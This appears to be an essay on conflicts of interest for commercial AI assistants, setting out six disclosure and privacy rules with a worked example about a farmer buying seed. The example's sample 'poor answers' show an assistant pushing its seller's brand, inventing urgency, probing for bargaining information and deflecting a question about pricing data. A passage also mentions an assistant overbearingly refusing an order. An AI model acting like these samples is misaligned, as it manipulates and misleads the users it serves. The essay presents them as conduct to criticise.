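In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) describe an "agentic loyalty problem", in which an assistant can be generally aligned with someone's goals but still favor the company that deploys it when money is at stake. They want developers to train for loyalty as well as the usual three aims.

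Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that if a company makes its assistant seem attentive and knowledgeable, users will treat it as an adviser, so the company should accept an adviser's duties, including loyalty. The assistant would then disclose a conflict of interest whenever a reasonable person would think the assistant was compromised. For example, if payday lenders had funded the platform, the assistant would say so when a user asked about small-business loans. If the conflict was serious enough, the assistant could refuse to advise.

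Erickson would also forbid an assistant from harming users with what they tell it. That would rule out using a farmer's own yields to charge him more. It might not rule out using his neighbours' yields, since he never supplied them.

The business that deploys the assistant can object that it is a client too. It pays for the model and may reasonably want the assistant to act as a salesman. Desai and Riedl themselves say that Acme's assistant would legally be Acme's agent, not the customer's. A business can also have good reasons to overrule users. In one of OpenAI's examples, a maths tutor gives hints but won't solve the problem, even if the pupil insists, and it would be a worse tutor if it always sided with the pupil.

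What the assistant should say and do depends largely on what the user has been led to expect. A customer on Acme's website can see that the assistant is Acme's. A farmer who has asked an "AI Ag Advisor" for help over three seasons has less reason to think of it as a salesman. A company can fairly offer a sales assistant or an adviser, but it shouldn't advertise an adviser and then instruct it to sell.

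Loyalty to one person can also hurt others. Suppose two farmers who use the same assistant want to rent the same field, and one has told it he would pay up to $280 an acre. The most helpful advice for the other would be to offer $281. To be loyal to both, the assistant has to keep each farmer's limit out of its advice to the other.

People outside the relationship need protection too. An assistant selling a farmer's land can keep his lowest price secret, but it shouldn't deny that the well is polluted. Huang and colleagues limit loyalty in this way. They expect assistants to be truthful, and they left out cases where the law requires the client to disclose something.

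A loyal assistant might also become overbearing, for example by refusing to order expensive seed from a dealer the farmer likes. Erickson answers that an adviser should inform and warn people while respecting their choices. The assistant could tell the farmer what the seed costs elsewhere and then place the order.

### Six rules for an assistant

**The assistant should say when the provider has a stake in its advice.** It should state how much the provider would earn from a recommendation, since vague warnings do little good. It should leave out the disclosure when the provider has nothing to gain, as with free advice on planting dates, because clients may then distrust good advice. Disclosure is technically easy because the provider knows its own commissions. The main cost is lost sales.

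**The assistant should answer questions about client data truthfully.** The company should give it a short, dated statement of how client data is used in training, pricing, trading and product development. If the statement doesn't cover a question, the assistant should say that it doesn't know. The company can test this by asking the same question in a hundred different ways and comparing the answers with the statement.

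The assistant should never reveal one client's secrets to another. The company should give it only the current client's records, so that it has no other client's secrets to repeat. Comparisons between farms can still be useful, but an average price from only a few farms can reveal what one of them paid. Requiring a minimum number of farms in each comparison would reduce this risk, though a farmer with unusual crops might then get no comparison.

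**The assistant should not draw out information for the provider to use in bargaining.** It should ask only for facts that could change its advice, and explain why it needs them. If a farmer wants help choosing seed, it should ask about his soil but not when his loan is due. The due date does matter when he is deciding how soon to sell grain, but a provider that also buys grain would then learn that he is under pressure. The assistant should warn him before he answers, or the provider should keep that conversation from its grain buyers. An auditor could check for unnecessary questions by reading a sample of conversations. A provider that profits from hard bargaining would lose money by following this rule.

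**The assistant should give the same advice whatever the provider's stake.** A company can test this by asking its assistant the same 1,000 questions about seed twice, reversing the commissions the second time. If the assistant recommends Brand A 620 times when Brand A pays $8 a bag and Brand B pays $3, but only 480 times when the commissions are reversed, the commissions have changed 14% of the recommendations. If each question came from a farm that buys 100 bags and follows the advice, those 140 recommendations would earn the company an extra $70,000.

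The simplest way to pass this test is to hide the commissions from the model until it has chosen a seed. A separate step can then add them to the answer, so the farmer still learns about them. But the test won't detect bias that comes from suppliers' marketing material, and a company could still pass by stocking only the brands that pay it well.

**The assistant should suggest independent advice when the stakes are high.** By default, OpenAI tells its models to suggest a qualified professional for legal, medical and financial questions where appropriate, but developers can change this. For questions about seed, the adviser should be someone who doesn't sell it. A $300 consultation makes sense for a $60,000 order but not for an order of ten bags. If the assistant adds the suggestion to every answer, farmers will soon ignore it.

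### A farmer asks about seed

Suppose a farmer asks an input seller's assistant which corn seed to buy. The seller offers its own brand and Brand B, and has quoted him $60 and $48 an acre. A poor answer might be:

> Our own brand is the top choice for farms like yours, and members love it! Prices may go up soon. When do you need to order, and has anyone else given you a quote?

The assistant hasn't said what the seed would add to his harvest or what the company earns from it. Its two questions wouldn't improve the advice, but the seller would learn from the answers how urgently he needs seed and whether it has a competitor.

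The farmer then asks whether his yields affect the price. The assistant replies:

> We take your privacy seriously and never sell your data. Your price reflects many factors, including your location and the size of your order.

All of this could be true, but he didn't ask whether the company sells his data, and the "many factors" could include his yields.

A better answer to his first question would be:

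> On soils like yours, our own brand yielded three bushels an acre more than Brand B in 42 trials last year. That difference could easily be luck. Even if it is real, it is worth about $12 an acre, and our seed costs you $12 more. I would choose Brand B. We earn about $8 a bag on our own brand at the standard price and $3 on Brand B. For an order this large, you may want to ask an agronomist who doesn't sell seed.

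When he asks about his yields, the assistant would say:

> Yes. The company uses your yields and those of similar farms to set your price. You were quoted $60 an acre, but the standard price is $50, and you can ask for that instead. Our seed would then cost only $2 an acre more than Brand B, so I would choose ours. Deleting your records would not help much, because the company could still estimate your price from farms like yours.

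The second answer reverses the recommendation in the first. Three extra bushels may not be worth $12 an acre when the difference could be luck, but they are a reasonable gamble at $2. The farmer couldn't have chosen well without knowing about the standard price, so an honest assistant would ideally mention it the first time. The seller also gains from the honest answer here, because it sells its own brand at $50 to someone who would otherwise have bought Brand B. But honesty costs the seller $10 an acre when the farmer would have paid $60 anyway.

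If nobody has told the assistant how the company sets prices, it could still give a useful answer:

> I don't know. The privacy policy lets the company use your yield data to tailor its offers, which could include prices, but I can't see how it sets prices. You could ask the sales office for a written answer, and get a quote from another dealer before you order.

If the company has ordered the assistant to keep its pricing secret, the assistant should say that it can't discuss how the company sets prices. The farmer would learn less from this, but he would at least know that the assistant hadn't answered his question.
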